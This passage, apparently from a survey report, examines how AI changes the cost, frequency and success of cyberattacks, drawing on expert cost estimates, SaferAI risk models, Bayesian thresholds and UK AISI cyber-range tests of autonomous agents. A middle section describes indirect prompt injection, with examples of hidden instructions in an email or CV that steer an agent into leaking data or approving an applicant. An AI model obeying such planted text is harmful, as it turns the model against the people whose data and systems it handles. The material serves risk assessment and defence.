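For an attack with these average shares, an AI that made weaponization free would cut the total cost to 64% of the original. If reconnaissance were free too, the total would fall to 45%, and the same budget would pay for about 2.2 times as many attacks. To make attacks ten times cheaper, an AI would have to save money in nearly every phase. Costs were spread more evenly in the major data breaches than in the other attacks, so help with a single phase would save a smaller share of the total in those breaches.

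These numbers are rough. Excluding a single case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, lowers the average cost of the last phase from $525,000 to $16,500. The experts also estimated the cost of repeating a known attack from a detailed description, which is presumably cheaper than devising it. And because the estimates are based on days of expert work, they assume that the attacker has an expert. A novice could not have completed some of these phases in any amount of time.

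Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking exercises with a checkable solution. The challenges came from Pattern Labs, a company that had kept them unpublished so that models wouldn't have seen them in training. The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations of a generic approach.

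Its success rate was 40% on challenges about staying hidden, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Partly on this basis, the team concluded that existing tests neglected evasion and persistence (keeping access over a long period), where AI showed significant potential. They linked these skills mainly to the installation and command-and-control phases. But those two phases together made up less than 10% of the average attack's cost in their survey, so even fully automating them would have saved attackers little. Better evasion could still matter a great deal if it made attacks more likely to succeed, but a map of costs doesn't measure the chance of success.

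The framework was meant to produce a "cost differential score" for each model, based on time, success rate, the skill needed and how easily the AI could repeat a task across targets. The published results are mainly solve rates, plus a colour-coded chart of potential savings by phase. These results are hard to convert into that score, because a model that solves 40% of a set of exercises might save an attacker 40% of the work or none of it, depending on whether the attacker can tell which attempts worked and finish the rest.

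### What has changed since the first test

In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a research summary from April 2025, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa wrote that the models of the time were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That result is now mostly of historical interest.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the same 12 hard challenges by November 2025, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The testers gave the models 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if one attempt succeeded, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with Gemini 2.0 Flash's score of 1. Still, after eight months the benchmark could measure little further improvement, although it was meant to track progress for years.

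Google DeepMind had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, which cover all seven types of attack and require several stages in a row. Gemini 3 Pro could do nearly all of the separate tasks but solved none of these challenges from start to finish, so a score on single steps was a poor measure of the ability to chain them. The company concluded that the model had passed its alert threshold, a warning level, but not the threshold for severe risk.

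That gap soon stopped being reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models had already progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to tasks that usually take ten years of experience in 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out "critical" capabilities in Astra, after rating its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

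The survey of costs remains more useful than the test scores because it describes attacks without AI and can serve as a baseline for any later model. Google DeepMind still uses this approach. For Gemini 3 Pro, it asked one or two experts per attack to estimate the cost of each phase, and estimated how much of that phase foreseeable AI could automate.

### When cheaper steps lead to more attacks

Lower costs don't necessarily mean more attacks. The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, a set of forecasts by an AI research group, begins with the question of why attacks aren't already more frequent. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of a given kind each week, something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000.

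The Institute considers two kinds of limit on the number of attacks. The first is a *rate-limiting step*, which becomes much harder the more often attackers do it. For instance, ransomware groups may run out of easily hacked companies. The second is a *thermostatic effect*, an outside reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as retaliation or a police crackdown. The Institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase attacks if it helps with every rate-limiting step, there is no important thermostatic effect, and it doesn't help defenders as much. These are sufficient conditions, but the forecasts also treat them as necessary.

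The first condition holds in this simple example. Suppose one member of a gang breaks into ten firms a month, and the gang's money launderers can handle ten ransoms a month. If an AI speeds up the break-ins tenfold but more launderers are very hard to find, the gang still collects only ten ransoms a month, because laundering limits the total.

Now suppose that laundering only takes time. A criminal works 160 hours a month and spends 8 hours on each break-in and 8 on laundering each ransom, which is enough time for ten attacks. If AI cuts the break-in to 48 minutes, each attack takes 8.8 hours and the criminal can complete 18 a month. Attacks rise by about 80% even though laundering is no faster. This doesn't contradict the Institute's argument, because laundering here doesn't get harder with repetition and so isn't rate-limiting in the Institute's sense. But an analyst can't dismiss a threat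 just because AI doesn't speed up one slow step. That step must also depend on something scarce that the attacker can't replace with the time saved elsewhere.

The number of completed attacks is also an imperfect measure of harm. In the first version, the gang could break into 100 firms and demand money only from the ten richest. It would collect the same number of ransoms, but they would be larger, and it would have broken into 90 more firms.

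The other two conditions are matters of degree. The Institute expects police action to increase only if the situation gets much worse, so the increase would limit a surge in attacks but not prevent its early stages. Defenders benefit from AI too, as the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* notes, but whether they gain as much as attackers will vary by target. A bank that uses AI to fix its software may gain more than its attackers, while a small firm with nobody to install the fixes may gain less.

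The Institute published forecasts for denial-of-service attacks and phishing. It expects growth in denial-of-service attacks that imitate real use of a website, because AI can tailor them to each site. It expects little growth in attacks that simply flood a network, since these depend on a supply of easily hijacked machines and poorly protected victims. It expects AI agents to increase phishing scams that target many individuals and involve a conversation. It thinks agents could also remove the bottlenecks in scams aimed at a few wealthy people, but that these scams may not increase, because the number of wealthy people is limited.

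The Institute was more cautious about attacks that spread from one computer through a company's network. It thought these might not increase substantially without specially trained agents, or even AI as capable as a typical human expert. The AI-run espionage campaign that Guru and colleagues described suggests that the Institute underestimated what agents could do.

These forecasts rest on the Institute's judgement, and the Institute describes DeepMind's work as far more detailed and better grounded in data. But it fairly criticises that work for ignoring how attackers and defenders respond to each other and for leaving out tasks such as money laundering. The Kill Chain ends when the attacker achieves the technical objective, so anyone who uses it to map attacks will miss any bottleneck that comes afterwards.

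### AI tools as part of the attack surface

An organisation that deploys its own AI agent also changes its attack surface, whether or not its attackers use AI. If the accounting firm gives an agent a staff login to read the shared inbox, search client files and send replies, the map needs to include the outside text the agent reads, the data it can reach and the actions it can take.

The outside text is the new entry point. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails, one of which contains hidden instructions to share private data or misuse the agent's permissions. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives another example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A job applicant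 hides a sentence in a CV telling the AI that screens applications to approve it.

The software around a model can also have ordinary flaws. The security firm Varonis found one in a Google Cloud service that powers chatbots, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter. Before it was patched, the flaw could have let attackers hijack customers' conversations and trick them into handing over sensitive information. A patch can permanently fix a flaw like that, but David C doubts that anything will permanently fix prompt injection.

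The reason is that a language model doesn't enforce a separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. A database can receive commands and data separately, which is how programmers prevent SQL injection, where an attacker types something into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can train a model to give priority to some instructions, or mark which parts of the text are data. Both make attacks harder, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the data.

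David C therefore recommends treating prompt injection as a case of the *confused deputy* problem. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. The problem is older than AI agents. The Windows service in Chen's 2016 post is an example, and programmers can fix a service like that by making it check who is asking. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable", because no check can guarantee that they will ignore an instruction hidden in what they read.

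The agent changes what an attacker needs. Without it, an outsider who wants the accounting firm's client records needs a password, a flaw in the login service or an employee who falls for a trick. With the agent, sending an email may be enough. In CVSS terms, the attack requires no privileges, and it requires no user interaction if the agent reads the inbox automatically. To find out how much risk the agent adds, an analyst would compare the firm with and without it.

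The attacker may still need some information, such as what the agent can do and how it responds to different wordings. David C expects attackers to have to refine their instructions over several tries. They can try as many times as they like unless the firm logs the agent's failed actions, which would give it a chance to notice.

To find the worst case, David C suggests asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An agent that can only draft replies for a person to check exposes much less than one that can send client files to any address. The post also includes a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the accounting firm's agent couldn't open other clients' files while it read a stranger's email. The rule may also block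 some of the agent's most useful work, such as looking something up in response to a stranger's email.

A map of this kind shows what an outsider could do through the agent, but gives no probabilities. Suppose two firms have agents with identical permissions, but one agent follows 1 in 20 planted instructions and the other follows 1 in 10,000. Out of 1,000 malicious emails, about 50 would work at the first firm and probably none at the second, but their maps would be identical. Maps of how much time and money each step takes also leave out probabilities. An attack with five steps that each take little time and money succeeds 59% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of working once the previous ones have, but only 3% of the time if that chance is 50%.

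## Expert estimates that turn the threat model into numbers

A map of an attack becomes an estimate of risk once analysts add four numbers: how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated all four for nine kinds of attack, with and without AI. SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' safety frameworks, led the project, which appeared in December 2025. Its central formula is:

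expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 10 gangs each make 100 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected result is 50 successes a year, which cause $50 million in harm. AI could raise any of the four numbers, so the formula includes effects of scale that a comparison of single attempts would miss. Moderate increases also compound, so if each number rises by 20%, the harm slightly more than doubles.

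### How the models work

A companion paper describes the general method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The modellers combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations in the cyber case, and discard those that are unrealistic, rare or nearly identical to others.
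2. Break each scenario into the four numbers, and break the attack itself into steps, mostly tactics from the ATT&CK catalogue.
3. Estimate every value for a baseline in which AI gives attackers negligible help.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI can do. The cyber models use scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had an AI that could do tasks of a given difficulty.
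6. Combine the estimates in a simulation, so that the result is a range of possible harm and not a single figure.

The modellers include only tactics that the attacker must succeed at for the whole attack to work. When a tactic splits into several techniques, they combine the techniques' chances of success by one of three rules. For example, two techniques might work 50% and 40% of the time, independently of each other. Under AND, the attacker needs both, so the chance of success is 20%. Under OR, either is enough and the attacker can try both, so the chance is 70%. Under CHOICE, either is enough but the attacker can try only one, perhaps because using it rules out the other or risks exposure. The chance is then 50% if the attacker picks the better one. AND and OR work as they do in Schneier's attack trees, with probabilities in place of costs.

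The modellers describe attackers using a five-level scale of operational capacity (OC) from the research organisation RAND. The scale classifies operations, but the modellers apply it to the people who carry them out.

| Level | Who and with what |
|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 |
| OC3 | About ten experienced professionals with several months, up to $1 million and existing infrastructure for attacks |
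| OC4 | A leading institution with strong cyber capabilities |
| OC5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The nine scenarios cover all five levels.

| Attacker | Target | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms | Redirect an invoice payment through deceptive email |
| OC2 | Organisations with valuable data, such as clinics and law firms | Steal data with purchased logins and threaten to publish it |
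| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Steal logins and sell them to other criminals |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms | Overload a service, sometimes for a ransom |
| OC3 | Firms with 75 to 250 staff | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Ransomware |
| OC4 | A regional electricity company | Cause a local power cut |
| OC4 | An electricity company serving several US states | Cause a power cut affecting about a million customers |
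| OC5 | A large aerospace and weapons contractor | Steal designs and source code |

Murray and colleagues report efficacy uplift (in success per attempt) and volume uplift (in the number of attempts, including those by new attackers) as ratios. *Target uplift*, the extent to which AI lets attackers move on to larger or better-defended victims, has no formula. To look for signs of it, they model the ransomware and electricity scenarios in two versions each, one with a small target and one with a large target.

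### A ransomware attack without AI

The project published one model in full, which covers ransomware attacks on the smaller firms. The attacker is a gang of about ten people who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operator. They both copy and encrypt the victim's files, so they can also threaten to publish them.

No register of such gangs exists, so the modellers narrowed down a rough total. They assumed that 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware, extrapolating partly from LockBit, a large operation that had 193 such customers at its peak. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs, 40% of those (80) went after firms of this size, 40% of those (32) both copied and encrypted files, and 29% of those got in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

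They estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, based on three figures. A gang's working hours would allow about 150 attempts, records of successful attacks implied about 350, and a gang that needed one paid ransom a month to keep going would have to make about 400. They gave most weight to the working hours.

The chance of success comes from nine steps.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
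| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running the gang's own code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Finding the important systems and files | 85% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Gathering the files | 90% |
| Keeping contact with the gang's software | 90% |
| Sending the files out | 85% |
| Encrypting the firm's systems | 80% |

None of these probabilities is below 50%, but their product is 6.4%. At that rate, 10 gangs making 200 attempts each per year would succeed 128 times a year. Each success costs the victim an average of about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000. With the total rounded to $0.8 million, the annual harm comes to $102 million.

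The modellers compared this with gang incomes and with recorded ransom payments worldwide, and its size was plausible on both comparisons. An expert also reviewed each baseline model. To test whether reviewers would catch mistakes, the team secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. That is reassuring about gross errors, but the team tested only one reviewer this way, and the test can't show that the other nine values were right.

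### How experts estimated the effect of AI

For the AI-assisted version, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part in a Delphi study. Experts in a Delphi study make estimates separately, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, led the discussion.

Each question named a benchmark task and asked the experts to assume it was the hardest one an AI could reliably solve. The experts then estimated either how likely a gang with full use of that AI would be to complete a given step, or how many attacks it would attempt. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. Each expert did this for ten values at five levels of difficulty, making 50 estimates per round. The team didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at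 least 85% of the time.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. Cybench has about 40 capture-the-flag challenges, ranked for this study by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of real vulnerabilities that companies had paid rewards for. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the study team had an AI rank the tasks and an expert check some of the ranking.

Murray and colleagues then defined two levels of AI. The first represents the best scores they could find in October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% on BountyBench for an OpenAI agent. The second represents an AI that has mastered both benchmarks.

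The team improvised a way to convert a score into a level of difficulty. The OpenAI agent had solved five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. The team added those ranks to get 113, then added up the ranks of all tasks, starting with the easiest, until the next rank would have pushed the total past 113. They stopped at the 14th task. The model therefore assumes that the agent can solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

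The Delphi study took so much of the experts' time that the team ran it for only one scenario. For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five security specialists with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. Most of the project's findings on how much AI helps attackers therefore come from an AI model's estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values.

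The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different inputs. On each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every input from the range that expert considered plausible, and calculates the harm. Using one expert per run avoids pairing one person's optimism about a step with another's pessimism about the next. After 100,000 runs, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts were.

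### The same attack with AI

The published AI-assisted figures for the ransomware scenario come from the simulated experts. With October 2025 AI, the most common result in the simulation was harm of $103 million a year, almost the same as the baseline of $102 million. The two figures measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is the product of the most likely values, while the AI-assisted figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. When many uncertain numbers are multiplied together, the peak tends to fall well below the product of their most likely values. The same mismatch affects the chance of success, which appears to drop from 6.4% to 1.6% with AI even though the most likely value rises for most of the individual steps.

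For a fairer comparison, the AI columns below multiply the most likely AI-assisted values in the same way as the baseline, using unrounded figures.

| | Without AI | October 2025 AI | AI that has mastered both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Successful attacks a year | 128 | 282 | 623 |
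| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Annual harm | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |

On this calculation, October 2025 AI multiplies the harm by about 2.5. Efficacy uplift is 1.7, volume uplift is 1.3, and damage per success rises by roughly an eighth. The gain in efficacy comes from small improvements at several steps. The success rate rises most for running the gang's code, from 50% to 61%, and for getting into the network, from 60% to 66%.

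These products are only a rough guide because they leave out the uncertainty that the simulation was meant to capture. With October 2025 AI, 90% of the simulated results fell between $8.8 million and $1.7 billion, so the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. Much of that spread is unrelated to AI, because nobody knows whether there are 1 or 40 of these gangs.

### Results and disagreements

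In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with October 2025 AI than without it. It rose further in the models when the AI had mastered both benchmarks. The team included only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the result doesn't show how often AI raises expected harm across cyberattacks in general.

The amateur invoice fraud showed the largest uplift, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at writing personal messages and researching their recipients. Otherwise, AI didn't consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. The main source of change among the four numbers varied by scenario, but it was never attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would attract more police attention and require more infrastructure.

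Expected harm fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a top state. The simulated experts argued that 2025 AI could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible, but Murray and colleagues also found a technical cause. Some baseline ranges stretched far towards high values, which pulls up the average, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more even ranges. The average could then fall even if the simulated experts thought AI made hardly any difference. This effect may also have reduced the uplift in other scenarios.

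The evidence for target uplift was mixed. In the ransomware pair, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small firms but barely changed the number attacking large ones. In the electricity pair, more attackers went after the large company, especially with the stronger AI, but successful attacks rose less there than at the small company.

The ransomware scenario for smaller firms is the only one that both human and simulated experts estimated. The two groups mostly agreed on probabilities, with the simulated estimates within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply in the total, so if one group's figures for gangs, attempts and damage are each half of the other's, its total is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase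 in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the same pattern holds for the other eight scenarios, their results are lower than human experts would have estimated.

The human experts also disagreed with each other, often about matters that a test of hacking skill can't settle. Some expected AI to bring new gangs into ransomware. Others replied that the main obstacle was being accepted by an established operator, and LockBit had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some thought ransoms would rise because AI would find more damaging data to threaten victims with, while others thought ransoms depended on what the victim could afford. These disagreements again raised the Golden Gate Institute's question about what limits the number of attacks, which the nine experts didn't resolve despite using a structured procedure.

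Some answers also suggested that the task was too hard. One expert gave a value for an AI-assisted attack that was a third of the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability. In principle, experts whose guesses were further from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

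### Testing the method

The rule that every step must succeed makes the calculation manageable, but it ignores partial success. In the ransomware model, a gang that copies a firm's files but fails to encrypt them adds nothing to the total, even though some criminals now demand money for stolen files without encrypting anything. The rule also treats a failed step as the end of the attack, whereas a real intruder might find a way round it.

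Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give the wrong result if experts forget that the steps are related. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of two steps against the half of firms with weak security, and a 10% chance at each step against the other half, which have strong security. The average for each step is 50%, which suggests that 25% of attacks succeed. The true figure is 41%, because an attacker who gets past the first step is probably inside a weak firm. The team tried to address this by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. An expert would have to reason carefully to reach the right answer for the second step in this example, which is 82%.

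The risk models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI's capabilities, either by bypassing a developer's safeguards or by using an open-weight model. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that determined attackers could bypass the safeguards of the leading AI models at the time. They suggest that later versions of the risk models include the probability of getting access. If only 40% of the added harm in the ransomware table materialised because the other attackers couldn't use a capable model for the attack, the total with October 2025 AI would be about $164 million instead of $258 million. The risk models also leave out any new defences, including AI-based ones, that firms adopt in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while leaving out partial success lowers them. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out.

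The link between benchmarks and attacks is the weakest part of the evidence. Both benchmarks test technical hacking and neither tests persuasion, yet the largest uplift in the project was in invoice fraud, which is mostly persuasion. For the ransomware scenario, the team linked Cybench to ransom negotiations, partly because Cybench includes cryptography tasks and good encryption might improve the gang's bargaining position. The team conceded that the size of the ransom might have little to do with either benchmark. It also had no good match for moving between machines, and used Cybench because a few of its tasks involve more than one server.

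AI has improved since the scores behind the estimates were recorded. The BountyBench result was already out of date in October 2025, because nobody had added newer models to the public rankings. The "critical" capabilities that OpenAI could not rule out in Astra go far beyond finding one in eight of BountyBench's flaws. The column for an AI that has mastered both benchmarks therefore probably describes current AI better than the column for October 2025. Users can move up a level in this way because the experts estimated several levels of capability in advance. But the estimates stop at the hardest tasks in the benchmarks, so they don't show how much more harm a still more capable model would add.

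Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. Even the comparisons need care, since a narrower range from a simulated expert helped turn an increase into a decrease.

They defend the use of numbers by arguing that specific figures let experts see exactly where they disagree. The ransomware model, for example, contains an inconsistency that nobody could correct in a report that only called the risk "significant". Two of its three figures for attempts per gang, 350 and 400, assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the model later puts the success rate at 6.4%. At that rate, the same reasoning gives about 550 and 625 attempts, both above the 500 that the modellers treat as the top of the plausible range. If 550 were right,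 the baseline harm would be about $280 million instead of $102 million. The ratio between the AI-assisted and baseline figures wouldn't change as long as AI increased the attempts by the same proportion, so an error like this distorts the dollar amounts much more than the estimate of what AI adds.

In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates can be shown to be wrong in a way that verbal descriptions can't. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and records show no change from one year to the next, something in the model is wrong. A smaller predicted rise would be harder to check, because ransom payments and recovery costs already vary widely from year to year.

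### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

AI companies currently set thresholds by capability, and a model is either above the line or below it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues object that these thresholds do not measure how likely harm is or show developers how close they are to the line. They found only a few companies that had used numbers. Magic, which develops AI for coding, has a threshold for a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but the company later dropped the figure.

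Jackson and colleagues propose building thresholds on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact with a probability for each possible state, and arrows show which facts affect which. The SaferAI models are simple Bayesian networks, with benchmark scores at the top and annual harm at the bottom. New evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the nodes connected to it, so a developer can update the estimate without rebuilding the model.

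Their case study, on phishing, breaks the effect of AI into parts that researchers can measure or estimate separately: how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose and research their targets, how much of the supporting infrastructure they can automate, how many messages they send, and how well AI-based defences stop them. It is meant to show how general concerns about phishing can become variables in a network, and the paper doesn't propose a threshold.

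An invented example with far fewer nodes shows the arithmetic. Suppose AI personalises 20% of the phishing messages sent to a company. Staff fall for 10% of the personalised messages and 2% of the rest, so 3.6% of all messages succeed. If the personalised share grows to 60%, the success rate rises to 6.8%. If the company then installs a filter that stops half of the personalised messages and none of the others, the rate falls to 3.8%. If the risk threshold were 5%, the growth in AI use would push the rate above it and the filter would bring it back below. A threshold based only on the AI's capabilities would not account for the filter.

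Analysts can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its likely cause. In the original situation, personalised messages make up 20% of the total but contribute 2 percentage points of the 3.6% overall success rate. If an employee falls for a message and nobody knows how the attacker wrote it, the chance that AI personalised it is therefore 56%. Incident reports can help correct the estimates in this way, if good figures are available for the other nodes.

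Estimates in this field need to be kept up to date. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues criticised companies for concentrating on extreme cases, and described an AI taking over a fully patched, well-defended corporate network on its own as a low-probability event for the time being. Seven months later, OpenAI's assessment of Astra cast doubt on that estimate. Jackson and colleagues' point that common attacks deserve more attention is still fair, since a network can face both kinds of attack, but their probability would already need revising.

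A network still needs the evidence that the SaferAI models lacked. If nobody has measured how often staff fall for personalised messages, an expert has to guess, and the output is no more reliable than that guess. The network also can't determine what the threshold should be. The 5% in the invented example was arbitrary, and a hospital and a hobby club would have good reasons to choose different thresholds.

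## Tests in which AI systems attack simulated networks alone

The experts behind the SaferAI estimates had to guess how a score on isolated hacking exercises would carry over to an attack on a company. A more direct test gives an AI agent a goal in a simulated network and leaves it to work alone. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed the attack on the simulated company network used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). By November, two models were completing the attack on a much better protected network in every finished run. These results are strong evidence that an AI can run an intrusion, but their implications for a real company depend heavily on how the testers set up the network.

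### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

The "flag" in a capture-the-flag challenge is usually a hidden string of text that proves the contestant broke in. The format comes from human competitions, so models are easy to compare with people. In one of the hardest events of 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human field and between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world.

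The institute's own suite has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%.

A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines. The agent has to find out what is there, plan a route, link many steps together and recover when something fails. One of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a model that completed 3 runs in 10 would be succeeding at 96.3% of the steps it tried. Raising that to 98.4% would double its completion rate to 6 in 10. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump on a range. The need to complete every step also helps explain how Gemini 3 Pro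 could do nearly all the separate tasks in Google DeepMind's harder challenges and still finish none of the challenges.

### Conditions that change the result

A reader who wants to know what a range result implies should check six things:

- Where did the agent start? It might begin outside the network, on a machine inside it, or with a staff account. A start further in skips part of the attack chain.
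- Did the testers plant a weakness? A planted route guarantees that the range has a solution. A real network may have dozens of routes or none that the agent can find.
- Was there an active defender? Protective software can block some attacks automatically, but a defender who notices the intruder can also cut off its access and repair the flaw.
- Were the model's safeguards on? With them off, the test measures what the model can do. With them on, it measures what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.
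- How many runs were there, and what counted as success?
- How much time and money could each run use? An agent may fail only because its budget ran out.

The rule for counting successes can affect a test's result as much as the choice of model. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a range on each independent attempt. It then has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a tester who requires only one success will almost certainly record the range as solved. That rule is appropriate if an attacker can fail repeatedly without consequences. If the target shuts the attacker out after one failure, the relevant figure is the 30% chance of success on a single attempt.

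Testers can learn how much one condition matters by changing it while holding the others fixed. The US Department of Energy describes two ways to do this in Stormbreaker, its system for evaluating AI models. Testers can vary a component, such as the model's instructions, its tools or the environment, or they can make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

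The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts by Digital Watch's count. This reverses the two models' order on the expert-level tasks, though a difference of one run in ten could easily be chance.

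In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same article puts GPT-5.5's total at 3 instead of 2. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the difference between 3 and 6 successes reflects a real improvement. Two equally good models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time in ten attempts each.

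The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical machinery. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* dates this to the institute's update of 13 May. An attack on a real industrial control system could cause physical damage, so threat models now have to consider a wider range of targets. The result doesn't show how much damage would follow, because the simulation leaves out much of what determines the harm, such as whether a plant's staff could switch to manual control.

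The institute had put a route through each range, so the tests couldn't show whether a model would find one in a network whose designers had tried to leave none.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a company network that the institute built with no intentional route to compromise. The design went through threat modelling and a security review. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research.

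*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated network that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build and whose architecture the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection software. The agents were told to gain administrator control of the research section and received no further guidance. They had no logins and could not use the internet.

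The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are good evidence that it is reliable on this cyber range, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in all twelve runs about one time in 20.

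*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and some coverage compared this with the model's five hours. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) rightly objects to that comparison, since building a network and breaking into one are different jobs.

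How the Astra models succeeded may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. An agent that can make new tools during a $168 run undermines the Kill Chain's assumption that attackers have to reuse old ones.

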